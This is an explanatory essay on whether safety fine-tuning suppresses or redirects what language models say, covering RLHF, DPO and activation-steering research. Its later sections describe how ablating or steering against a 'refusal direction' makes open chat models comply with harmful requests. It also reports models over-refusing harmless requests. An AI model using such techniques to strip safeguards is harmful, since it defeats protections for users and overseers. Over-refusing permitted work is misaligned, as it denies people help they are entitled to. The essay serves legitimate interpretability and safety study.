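# Does safety fine-tuning suppress or redirect what language models say? The evidence from activation steering

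## What safety fine-tuning does and how researchers read a model's activations

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to decline some requests and to change its answers to others. A company first trains the model on an enormous body of text, then on far less material to behave as an assistant, and most of the safety work happens in that second stage. The effect on behaviour is easy to see, since a finished chat model will usually decline to explain how to burn down a neighbour's house.

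Researchers disagree about what safety fine-tuning does inside the model. Some think it suppresses unwanted content that the model could still produce, and does so in much the same way in every model. Others think it moves the model's internal states toward preferred regions, which differ from one model to the next. Much of the evidence comes from activation steering, experiments in which researchers alter a model's internal numbers while it runs and observe how its answers change. Judging that evidence requires knowing what the training optimises and what experiments on internal numbers can establish.

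### From pretraining to a chat model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) until it predicts the next token of real text well. Meta's Llama Team pretrained the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens.

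The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, shows the Llama base model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, an online gambling law and that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answers the same prompt with two sentences on Bush and his dates in office.

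Before pretraining its base models, the Llama Team removed websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information, along with known adult sites, from the training data. So if a Llama chat model lacks some piece of harmful knowledge, that knowledge may have been missing before any safety fine-tuning, and only a comparison with the base model can show whether it was.

The first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. They usually score only the answer tokens, so the model does not learn to imitate users, and they wrap each exchange in a fixed template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. For safety, some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues,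 2025) describes training on refusals as the main way developers make models harmless. But fine-tuning can teach a model something broader than its developers intended. The same paper notes that models trained on refusals can also refuse harmless requests such as "Tell me how to kill a Python process", where the process is only a running program. The Llama Team found that its models apologised too much, and had to rebalance the share of training examples containing phrases like "I'm sorry".

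### Learning from preferences

Example answers show a model what to write but not what to avoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, which adds a signal about what to avoid.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the approach at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, starting from the base model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and did the supervised step with about 13,000 prompts and written demonstrations. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly, using another 31,000 prompts. Labelers preferred the outputs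 of the resulting model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Toxicity improved more modestly, with about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language.

The reward model turns comparisons into scores through a simple assumption. If answer y₁ to prompt x has score r(x, y₁) and answer y₂ has score r(x, y₂), then

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

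where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Developers do not let the language model chase this score freely. They maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from (normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning), and KL is a measure of how far the probabilities of the two have drifted apart. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

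The same paper states the exact solution of this problem, and it is worth a look, because it describes what ideal preference training would do to a model's answers:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1. Two answers with the same reward keep their old odds relative to each other. A badly scored answer becomes rare, but its probability never reaches zero if the starting model could produce it at all. Real training only approximates this optimum, and the formula doesn't specify how the weights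 produce the new probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to do away with the separate reward model. Turned around, it expresses the reward of an answer through the trained model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Preferences depend only on the gap between two rewards, so the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, developers minimise

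−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

DPO trains a model to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than it did before training. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more. Because probabilities sum to one, the lost probability goes to other answers, which the labeler did not compare. The Llama Team added a term to their loss partly to keep the probability of preferred answers from falling.

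People often call all of these methods "RLHF". Lambert notes this broad usage and lists Llama 3 among the models trained with RLHF. Yet *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, the current model typically writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and developers fine-tune on the chosen answers. The team also tried PPO, but it needed more compute and performed worse, especially on instruction following. Human preferences therefore shaped the Llama 3.1 instruct models through both the reward model and DPO, but the main recipe had no reinforcement learning step in the narrow sense. Findings about Llama models are thus findings about RLHF only in the broad sense of the term. The term is even looser for newer recipes, such as the 2026 pipelines Lambert describes, which add heavy reinforcement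 learning on problems with checkable answers and then merge several specialist models into one.

*LIMA* proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Lambert grants that a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general account, because reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of tests. Because his counterexample concerns mathematics, it doesn't show whether teaching a model to refuse changes it more deeply than teaching it a format.

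The training objectives above cannot settle this because they score only text, not the model's internal states. A network could satisfy the same objective through quite different internal computations, so researchers have to examine those internal states to find out which computations a model uses.

### The residual stream

The chat models in these experiments are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token the model carries a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. The vector begins as a fixed code for the token, and then each layer adds to it twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer, leaving out some details, as

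x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), then xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part processes the token's own vector. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call its value for one token at one layer an activation. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so what an early layer adds can remain until the end unless a later layer adds its opposite. This also makes crude experiments possible, because a researcher who adds a vector to the stream by hand is doing roughly what a layer does.

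Most of the tools also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) cite support for the hypothesis for concepts ranging from simple ones such as sentiment to complex ones such as truthfulness and political ideology. They claim only that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough to work with, not that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer and model.

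### Finding a concept in the activations

The oldest tool is the linear probe. A researcher gathers activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, and fits a simple classifier, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w a vector of weights and b a constant. Success on new texts shows only that the activations contain information about the property in an easily readable form. Later layers may not use that information. For example, if a probe can still identify the harmful topic a user raised from the activations of a chat model that refuses the request, training has not erased the topic at that point in the network, but the refusal may or may not depend on what the probe found. If the classifier fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form no linear classifier can read.

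A second method skips the classifier. Take the average activation over texts of type A, take the average over texts of type B, and subtract:

v = mean(A) − mean(B).

This is the difference-in-means direction. *Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, uses the smallest possible case, subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". Using many texts on each side tends to average out accidental features of single examples, but not systematic differences between the groups. If the texts in group A are also longer or ruder, v will include length or rudeness along with the intended concept. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by using harmful requests for A and harmless ones for B. Like a probe, the direction alone establishes only a correlation, and researchers need an intervention to show that it affects behaviour.

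### Changing the activations

Steering by addition is the plainest intervention:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes in the opposite direction. In the tutorial's illustration, adding the "Love" vector while the model processes "I hate the world" shifts the internal representation toward that of "I love the world". Steering doesn't change the weights, and its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Ostermann and colleagues compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting a path across it. A steering experiment acts on a model that training has already shaped, so any conclusion about what training did requires a further inference.

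Directional ablation removes a component where steering adds one:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂.

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one, and the dot product h·v̂ measures how far the activation h extends in that direction. Ablation subtracts that much of v̂ from h, so the amount removed depends on the activation.

A two-dimensional example shows how the formulas work. Suppose group A averages (4, 3) and group B averages (2, 3). Then v = (2, 0) and v̂ = (1, 0). A new activation, h = (3, 4), lies 3 units along v̂, so ablation gives (3, 4) − 3·(1, 0) = (0, 4). Adding v once, which is the same as adding 2v̂, gives (5, 4). Both operations leave the second number at 4.

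The toy case also shows two risks of ablation. First, it sets h to 0 along this direction, which is beyond both groups' averages, including group B's average of 2. A model may behave strangely there because it seldom computes such activations. Second, ablation leaves a concept unchanged only if its direction is at right angles to v̂. For a concept along the diagonal, the unit vector (1, 1)/√2, ablation unintentionally lowers the value from about 4.9 to about 2.8. Ostermann and colleagues list this kind of entanglement among the open problems of steering. Real models represent far more than two concepts, and few of them are likely to be at right angles.

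If removing a direction (ablation) stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that direction, at least on the prompts tested. If adding the direction produces the behaviour where it was absent, the direction is enough to trigger it. Doing both gives much stronger evidence than doing either alone. Even so, Ostermann and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour does not prove that researchers understand the reasoning behind it.

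Probes, difference-in-means and the steering built on them all need a researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are the dictionary directions, and the f's measure how active each one is. Training penalises the SAE for reconstructing h badly and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. Researchers then collect the texts on which a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "insults" or "legal language". The label is a human judgement and can be wrong. The sum also reproduces the activation only approximately. Like a probe, an active feature shows that something is present. Turning the feature up or down is an intervention, and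 SAEs have a mixed record when used this way. Ostermann and colleagues cite an evaluation in which SAEs steered models less well than difference-in-means did, and later work that improved them by choosing features more carefully.

The last tool, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another instead of using a direction. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the second answer moves toward the first, the copied activation carries something that affects the answer. Unlike a steering vector multiplied by an arbitrary α, the inserted vector is one the model produced, although it is now combined with activations from a different prompt, which the model would not normally do.

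Researchers can also patch activations from one model into another. An instruct model has the same architecture as the base model it was made from and started with that model's weights, so an activation from one can be copied into the same place in the other. If the base model starts to refuse when it receives an activation from the instruct model, its later layers could already turn that activation into a refusal, and training need only have changed the computation before that point. If the base model's behavior doesn't change, either training changed the later layers too, or the two models no longer encode information in the same way.

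## Suppression and redirection: two claims and how to tell them apart

Copying activations between a base model and its instruct version can show where training changed the computation. Whether that change counts as suppression or redirection depends on how those terms are defined, and people who favour either description rarely define it in a way an experiment could test. They also write for different purposes, so their claims do not always conflict when they seem to.

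### Training as censorship

Wang and Göksel state the censorship view most bluntly, in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*. Wang studies digital surveillance and online censorship, and Göksel is a language model engineer. They define censorship as any deliberate suppression of content in an information system by a state or a company. By that definition, a company that trains a model to decline questions is a censor whatever its motives, though they add that censorship isn't always objectionable. They insist on the word for a political reason. "Alignment", the field's usual name for making models behave as people intend, sounds benign, and they think it hides the power of the companies that build models and of the governments that can pressure them.

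Their argument covers more than fine-tuning. Companies also filter the training data and add instructions and filters to the finished product. In the months before the 2024 US presidential election, for instance, OpenAI changed what ChatGPT users could read without changing the model's weights. It added a line to the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's message) telling the model to refuse general requests about voting procedures.

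Wang and Göksel's account of the mechanism, though, is broader than suppression. They write that most alignment research makes some kinds of output more likely and others less likely, and their examples include both. DeepSeek's Chinese chat model refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, which only withholds content. When asked about Taiwan, it replaces content by giving an answer that matches the Chinese government's position.

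Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, use "censorship" neutrally. They observe that safety training and censorship both aim to prevent outputs that the trainer doesn't want, and that people tend to say "censorship" only when they dislike the restriction. Their experiments steer models along a single axis between refusing and complying.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *Position* that alignment methods could serve authoritarian ends. They distinguish censorship, the total suppression of information, from manipulation, the distortion of a user's perception, and argue that the same techniques can do either. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline and 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether its responses are "safe". A model can meet the first requirement only by refusing, but it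 might pass the safety test with a slanted answer. They do not want alignment research to stop, because they think it prevents serious harm.

### Training as selection

The other view is that fine-tuning selects the desired responses from a much wider range of knowledge and abilities. A base model has learned from people with many different aims and skills, and it can continue most prompts in several incompatible ways. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers.

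Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the idea a mathematical form in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showing that preference training with a KL penalty is equivalent to approximate Bayesian updating. The starting model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same reading to training on problems with checkable answers, where only the source of the reward differs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" that the trained model is a predictive model conditioned on something, in the sense of conditional probability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base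 model can simulate.

Blocking is a special case of selection in this sense. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Training it means conditioning the base model on the absence of curses. So both camps can accept that training conditions a base model. They disagree about whether it conditions only on the absence of forbidden content or also on what a good answer should be like.

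### Uniformity and erasure

Whether training suppresses or redirects is a separate question from whether it affects every model in the same way. Suppression can differ between models because each company can choose its own forbidden topics, and Cyberey and Evans note that usage policies vary across organisations and jurisdictions. If every company instead redirected its models toward the same polite, hedging assistant, the models could all end up behaving much alike. So a difference between two chat models' answers doesn't show whether training suppressed or redirected either of them.

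"The same way" is also ambiguous, because two models can behave identically through different internal computations. Each network develops its own coordinates for its activations during pretraining, so researchers usually can't compare a direction in one model with a direction in another number by number. They can test whether the same procedure finds a direction with the same effect in both. The problem is less serious for a base model and its instruct version, which share their pretraining.

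Erasure, a third possibility, removes the internal representation of the content, whereas suppression and redirection can leave it intact. Output alone can't distinguish an erased answer from a perfectly suppressed one, because the model writes neither. But if a steering vector or a little unrelated training brings the content back without supplying it, safety fine-tuning had not erased it. Failure to recover the content is weaker evidence that it was erased, since a better method might succeed.

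Filtering the pretraining data can also keep content out of a model from the start. Ball and Hackemann consider this the deepest form of control and post-training changes shallower, because further training can undo them.

### A test for answers

A pure block is easy to write down. Let b(y) be 0 for forbidden answers and 1 for all others. In the form that Korbak and colleagues use, adapted to answers y to a prompt x, the blocked model is

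π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · b(y) / Z(x).

Blocking forbidden answers multiplies the probability of every permitted answer by the same factor, 1/Z(x). This factor is greater than 1 whenever the starting model sometimes gave a forbidden answer, so blocking those answers raises the probabilities of the permitted ones.

Preference training with a KL penalty instead follows the reweighting formula behind DPO:

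π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing this expression for an answer a by the same expression for an answer b gives

π(a | x)/π(b | x) = [π_ref(a | x)/π_ref(b | x)] · exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β).

The odds between two permitted answers change exactly when their rewards differ, which suggests a criterion for comparing the two views. Training suppresses if it lowers the chance of certain content and leaves the relative chances of all other content unchanged. It redirects if it changes which permitted answers the model favours, beyond what blocking the forbidden ones would cause. This is a working criterion and is not standard in the literature.

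Suppose a base model responds to some prompt with a harmful answer half the time, a refusal a tenth of the time and a safe answer otherwise. Here is what four different changes would do to it:

| Change | Harmful answer | Refusal | Safe answer | Refusal to safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 : 4 |
| Pure block: a filter discards harmful answers and the model tries again | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 : 4 |
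| Preference training with rewards −2, +1 and 0, and β = 1 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.54 | about 2 : 3 |
| A filter replaces each harmful answer with a refusal | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3 : 2 |
| A filter changes course in mid-answer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 : 9 |

The pure block doubles the refusal rate, from 10% to 20%, although nothing has encouraged the model to refuse. Someone who saw only this rise could easily conclude that developers had taught the model to refuse.

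The preference training row comes from multiplying 0.5 by e⁻², 0.1 by e and 0.4 by 1, which gives about 0.068, 0.272 and 0.4, and then dividing each by their sum. The change counts as redirection because the safe answer becomes less likely relative to a refusal, even though its own probability rises from 0.40 to 0.54. If the refusal had also received a reward of 0, the probabilities would have been about 0.12, 0.18 and 0.70. The ratio of refusals to safe answers would have stayed at 1:4, and the change would have counted as incomplete suppression.

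The last row of the table depends on the fact that models write one word at a time. Suppose harmful and safe answers both open with "Sure", while refusals open with "Sorry". If a filter steps in only when the text turns harmful, and forces a different word there, all of the blocked probability goes to the safe answer, because the model has already written "Sure" and can no longer open with "Sorry". Even a crude filter can therefore change the odds between permitted answers, depending on when it acts.

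Refusals need separate treatment for a related reason. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because of a filter outside the model. Most people would call that censorship, but under the criterion it counts as redirection toward refusals. A refusal is what censorship leaves in place of the removed text, so if every extra refusal counted as redirection, the censorship view would be false by definition. It is fairer to exclude refusals and check whether the relative odds of the substantive permitted answers changed.

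The formula can't distinguish suppression from redirection without measurements from both models, because it can be rearranged, as in DPO, to give a reward function for almost any change of either kind. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one, and a small shift in odds could come from either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cautions that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

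### Signatures in the activations

Comparing a base model's activations with those of its instruct version can answer some questions that can't be answered from outputs alone, because different kinds of change affect activations differently.

The two-dimensional example from the discussion of steering can illustrate both claims. In the base model, activations average (4, 3) for harmful requests and (2, 3) for harmless ones, so the averages differ by 2 along the first axis.

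If training ablated that axis, both averages would become (0, 3) and the distinction would vanish. If training translated the activations by (3, 0), the averages would become (7, 3) and (5, 3), with the gap intact. Contraction pulls every activation toward some point c:

h′ = c + k(h − c), with k between 0 and 1.

With c = (6, 1) and k = ½, the averages become (5, 2) and (4, 2). Both groups have moved toward c, and the gap between them has halved. Rotation changes the angle between two concepts. The difference between the groups starts as (2, 0), which is at right angles to a second concept along (0, 1). If training turned the difference into (0, 2), the two would be parallel, and every harmful request would also register as an instance of the second concept. Training might also leave the activations unchanged but alter how later layers use them.

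| Change from base to instruct model | What researchers would measure | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation along v | Variance along v falls toward zero, and a probe along v stops working | Suppression, or erasure if no other method recovers the concept |
| Translation | The mean moves, while the spread and the gaps between groups stay the same | Redirection if the shift alters substantive answers; suppression if it only triggers refusals on forbidden topics |
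| Contraction toward c | Distances from c shrink by the factor k, and variance shrinks by k² in every direction | Redirection toward a preferred region, with a different c in each model if the process isn't uniform |
| Rotation | The angle between two concept directions changes | Redirection, if a topic becomes tied to a new kind of answer |
| Same activations, different use | Activations match at a given layer, and the instruct model keeps its trained behaviour when it receives the base model's activations there | No erasure at that layer; a change in routing, the learned link between recognising a topic and choosing a response |

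The table gives working definitions of contraction and rotation, which are possible effects of safety training that evidence could support or rule out. Several changes could also occur together. For example, Cyberey and Evans's steering formula first removes an activation's component along their refusal–compliance vector (ablation) and then adds a chosen multiple of that vector (translation).

Suppression and redirection are changes that training might make, not changes a researcher makes afterwards. If ablating a direction stops an instruct model from refusing, it doesn't follow that training ablated anything. More plausibly, training strengthened the signal along that direction or taught later layers to respond to it.

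Some evidence supports the last row of the table. Marks and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder fitted to a base model's activations usually still works on the post-trained model, which suggests that most features keep their meaning. But the few features that matter for a refusal could change without much effect on the autoencoder's overall performance.

### Safe-completion training

A change OpenAI made to its safety training in 2025 is a good test of the definitions. The company had trained its reasoning model o3 to either comply fully or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this can fail. When given two prompts asking for the same details about setting off pyrotechnics, o3 fully answered the one with neutral technical wording and refused the more direct one.

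Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the answer itself. A safety score s runs from 0 for a serious violation of policy to 1 for full compliance, and a helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s.

A dangerous answer gets no credit, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little credit. When the model can't safely do what the user asked, it can still score well by explaining why and suggesting an alternative.

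Under the reweighting formula, if refusal training gives a refusal +3 and everything else 0, with β = 1, the same base model as before ends up refusing 69% of the time at the optimum, giving the harmful answer 17% of the time and the safe one 14%. When it doesn't refuse, the harmful answer is as likely relative to the safe one as it was in the base model. If safe-completion training instead scores the harmful answer 0, the refusal 0.1 and the safe answer 0.8, with β = 0.2, the safe answer takes 97% of the probability and the refusal less than 1%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a reward for refusing doesn't train a model to answer more safely when it does answer, which fits o3's behaviour on the pyrotechnics prompts.

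Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The two models were about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, but the safe-completion model was safer where the user's intent was unclear. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

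If both methods had started from the same model and only blocked the same unsafe answers, the remaining answers would have had the same mix. They didn't, so at least one of the methods redirects. However, much of the gain on malicious prompts came from replacing bare refusals with explanations and alternatives. A comparison that leaves refusals out would be fairer, but the paper doesn't report how the odds among substantive answers changed. It also doesn't compare either model with its base model.

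The unsafe answers also became less severe. In a set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version were moderately or highly severe, compared with 42.7% for o3. Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but the controlled pair showed a similar shift across the wider set of prompts. Yuan and colleagues call the pattern "consistent with a mechanism that redirects or partially abstracts". They are describing the text of the answers and did not examine activations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues a similar goal through activation steering, keeping a model's refusals but shaping them into explanations and constructive alternatives, so this kind of redirection doesn't require retraining.

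The comparison is also relevant to uniformity. One company trained successive models to respond differently to the same requests, so the responses a single developer trains for can change with its policy.

### Whether alignment removes useful information

Safe-completion training concerns requests that a policy restricts. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024; published at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in 2025) examined how alignment changes answers to ordinary open questions. Other researchers had found that chat models give less varied answers than base models, which might mean that training suppresses legitimate views. The study compared the 7-billion-weight base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended questions from online forums.

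The chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's. On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. The chat answers were also about eleven times as long. For the open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each chat answer covered what the base model had written, and how helpful the base model's answer was. Base model answers that included something the chat answer lacked tended to be poor. A single chat answer often combined points that the base model had made across several answers.

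The team also sorted answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model shifted markedly toward "both" and was more consistent from one attempt to the next. "Yes", "no" and "both" are all permitted answers and none is a refusal, so this shift is redirection even when refusals are left out. Training also suppressed some output, since the chat model largely stopped producing irrelevant text. Lake and colleagues found no evidence that training systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but a model that still gives the arguments for each side may give a plain "no" less often.

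They then tested whether the base model could produce the chat model's answers without further training. For each question, they gave it example answers from the chat model and a short summary of the target answer. On the forum questions, the best of five attempts overlapped with the chat model's answer by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The comparison favors the base model, which gets five tries and a summary containing part of the answer. Tests with a Mistral model gave broadly similar results. The team sees this as support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

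The evidence is limited to two sets of English questions and models of at most 7 billion weights, and Lake and colleagues warn against assuming that chat models will handle diverse views well where more is at stake. The imitation result is consistent with the reweighting formula, in which training multiplies probabilities that the starting model already assigns. It is weaker evidence about erasure, because prompting a base model can show only that it could already write like a chat model. Finding out whether the chat model still represents what it no longer writes requires experiments on the chat model itself.

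## Refusal as a single direction: the main evidence for suppression

The most influential experiments on the internals of chat models concern refusal, and at first sight they support suppression. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each one they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

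### One direction in each model

For each model, the team used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute difference-in-means vectors at many points in the network. They then tested these vectors on a second set of instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused refusals when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

They then tested the direction on 100 new harmful requests. They checked each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also used Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content, to rate each answer's safety, because an answer without a refusal phrase can still be harmless or nonsensical. Llama 3 8B normally used a refusal phrase in 95% of its answers, and Llama Guard rated 97% of them safe. With the direction ablated, 1% contained a refusal phrase and 15% were rated safe. Adding the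 direction made models refuse ordinary requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying the information could be dangerous.

This looks like a suppressor because ablation supplies no new content. If a model writes a blackmail note afterwards, safety fine-tuning had not erased that ability. Ablation also barely changed most other behaviour. Scores on most general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, and on a sample of harmless requests the modified Llama 3 8B gave almost the same answers as the original.

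The model can still write the words of a refusal after ablation. When Arditi and colleagues asked the modified Llama to repeat a sentence declining to give bomb-making instructions, it did so. When they asked which of five requests it would reject, it picked the same three as the original model, although the reason it gave for rejecting the one about Molotov cocktails was that it was a factual question. These are single examples, but they suggest that ablation doesn't remove the model's information about what a refusal is and which requests usually get one.

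The 13 results are weaker evidence that training does the same thing in every model. The team searched for the direction separately in each model, so they showed that one procedure works in 13 models, not that the models share a direction.

The models also differed in how they responded to a system prompt once the direction was removed. Llama 2 7B comes with a default system prompt that tells it to avoid harmful content. On the HarmBench benchmark, the modified model complied with 80% of harmful requests without that prompt and 23% with it. The same prompt made little difference to two modified Qwen models. So Llama 2 had a way of avoiding harmful answers that didn't depend on the ablated direction and that written instructions could trigger.

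### A dial between refusing and complying

Harmful and harmless requests differ in more than whether the model refuses them. Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt by how the model responded, rather than by whether the request was harmful, on a scale from −1 for full compliance to 1 for full refusal. They then weighted the activations by these scores to get a refusal–compliance vector.

The researchers tested eight models. Steering away from refusal lowered the average probability of refusing a harmful request from 0.97 to 0.06 in Llama 2 7B and from 0.94 to 0.16 in Qwen 7B, the most resistant model. Intermediate amounts of steering produced intermediate refusal rates. When they removed the component along the vector and added nothing back, the models refused about half the time.

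That last result seems to conflict with the earlier one, in which ablation almost eliminated refusals, probably because the two teams define zero differently. Cyberey and Evans measure from the average activation on prompts where it was unclear whether the model was refusing or complying, so removing the component leaves the model undecided. Arditi and colleagues set the component to a literal zero, which is apparently well within the range where the model complies.

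If a single direction controls how strongly a model refuses, developers have set that strength differently in different models. XSTest, a set of prompts that Cyberey and Evans also used, includes safe questions that sound dangerous. Before any steering, Gemma 2B refused these with an average probability of 0.39 and Llama 2 7B with 0.32, compared with 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.02 for Yi 1.5 6B. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Because developers don't publish their alignment data, outsiders can't easily tell which part of training caused these differences.

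Cyberey and Evans also found a second kind of suppression in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a Chinese reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before its answer, and the distilled models are smaller ones trained on its outputs. On sensitive topics, the distilled models skip the chain of thought and avoid the subject. The researchers call this "thought suppression" and found a separate vector for it. Steering against that vector got the models to discuss the topics again, so here too training had suppressed the content without erasing it. A single model can therefore have more than one mechanism for withholding content.

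### Why steering worked better in one direction

In a short workshop paper, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models were all easier to steer away from refusal than toward it. They gave each model harmful requests, such as "Can you help me steal money?", with two possible answers, one of which was a refusal, and measured how much steering changed the probability that the model would pick the refusal.

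They hypothesize that preference training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum, leaving more room to reduce it than to increase it. They say this needs further experiments.

Part of the asymmetry could come from measuring it in percentages. Suppose a model picks the refusal 95% of the time, and steering shifts the score behind that choice by the same amount in either direction. If a logistic function converts the score to a probability, a shift of +2 raises 95% to 99%, a gain of 4 points, while a shift of −2 lowers it to 72%, a loss of 23 points. The internal effect is symmetric, but the percentages make it look more than five times stronger when steering away from refusal. Any test made up only of requests that the model already refuses will have this problem.

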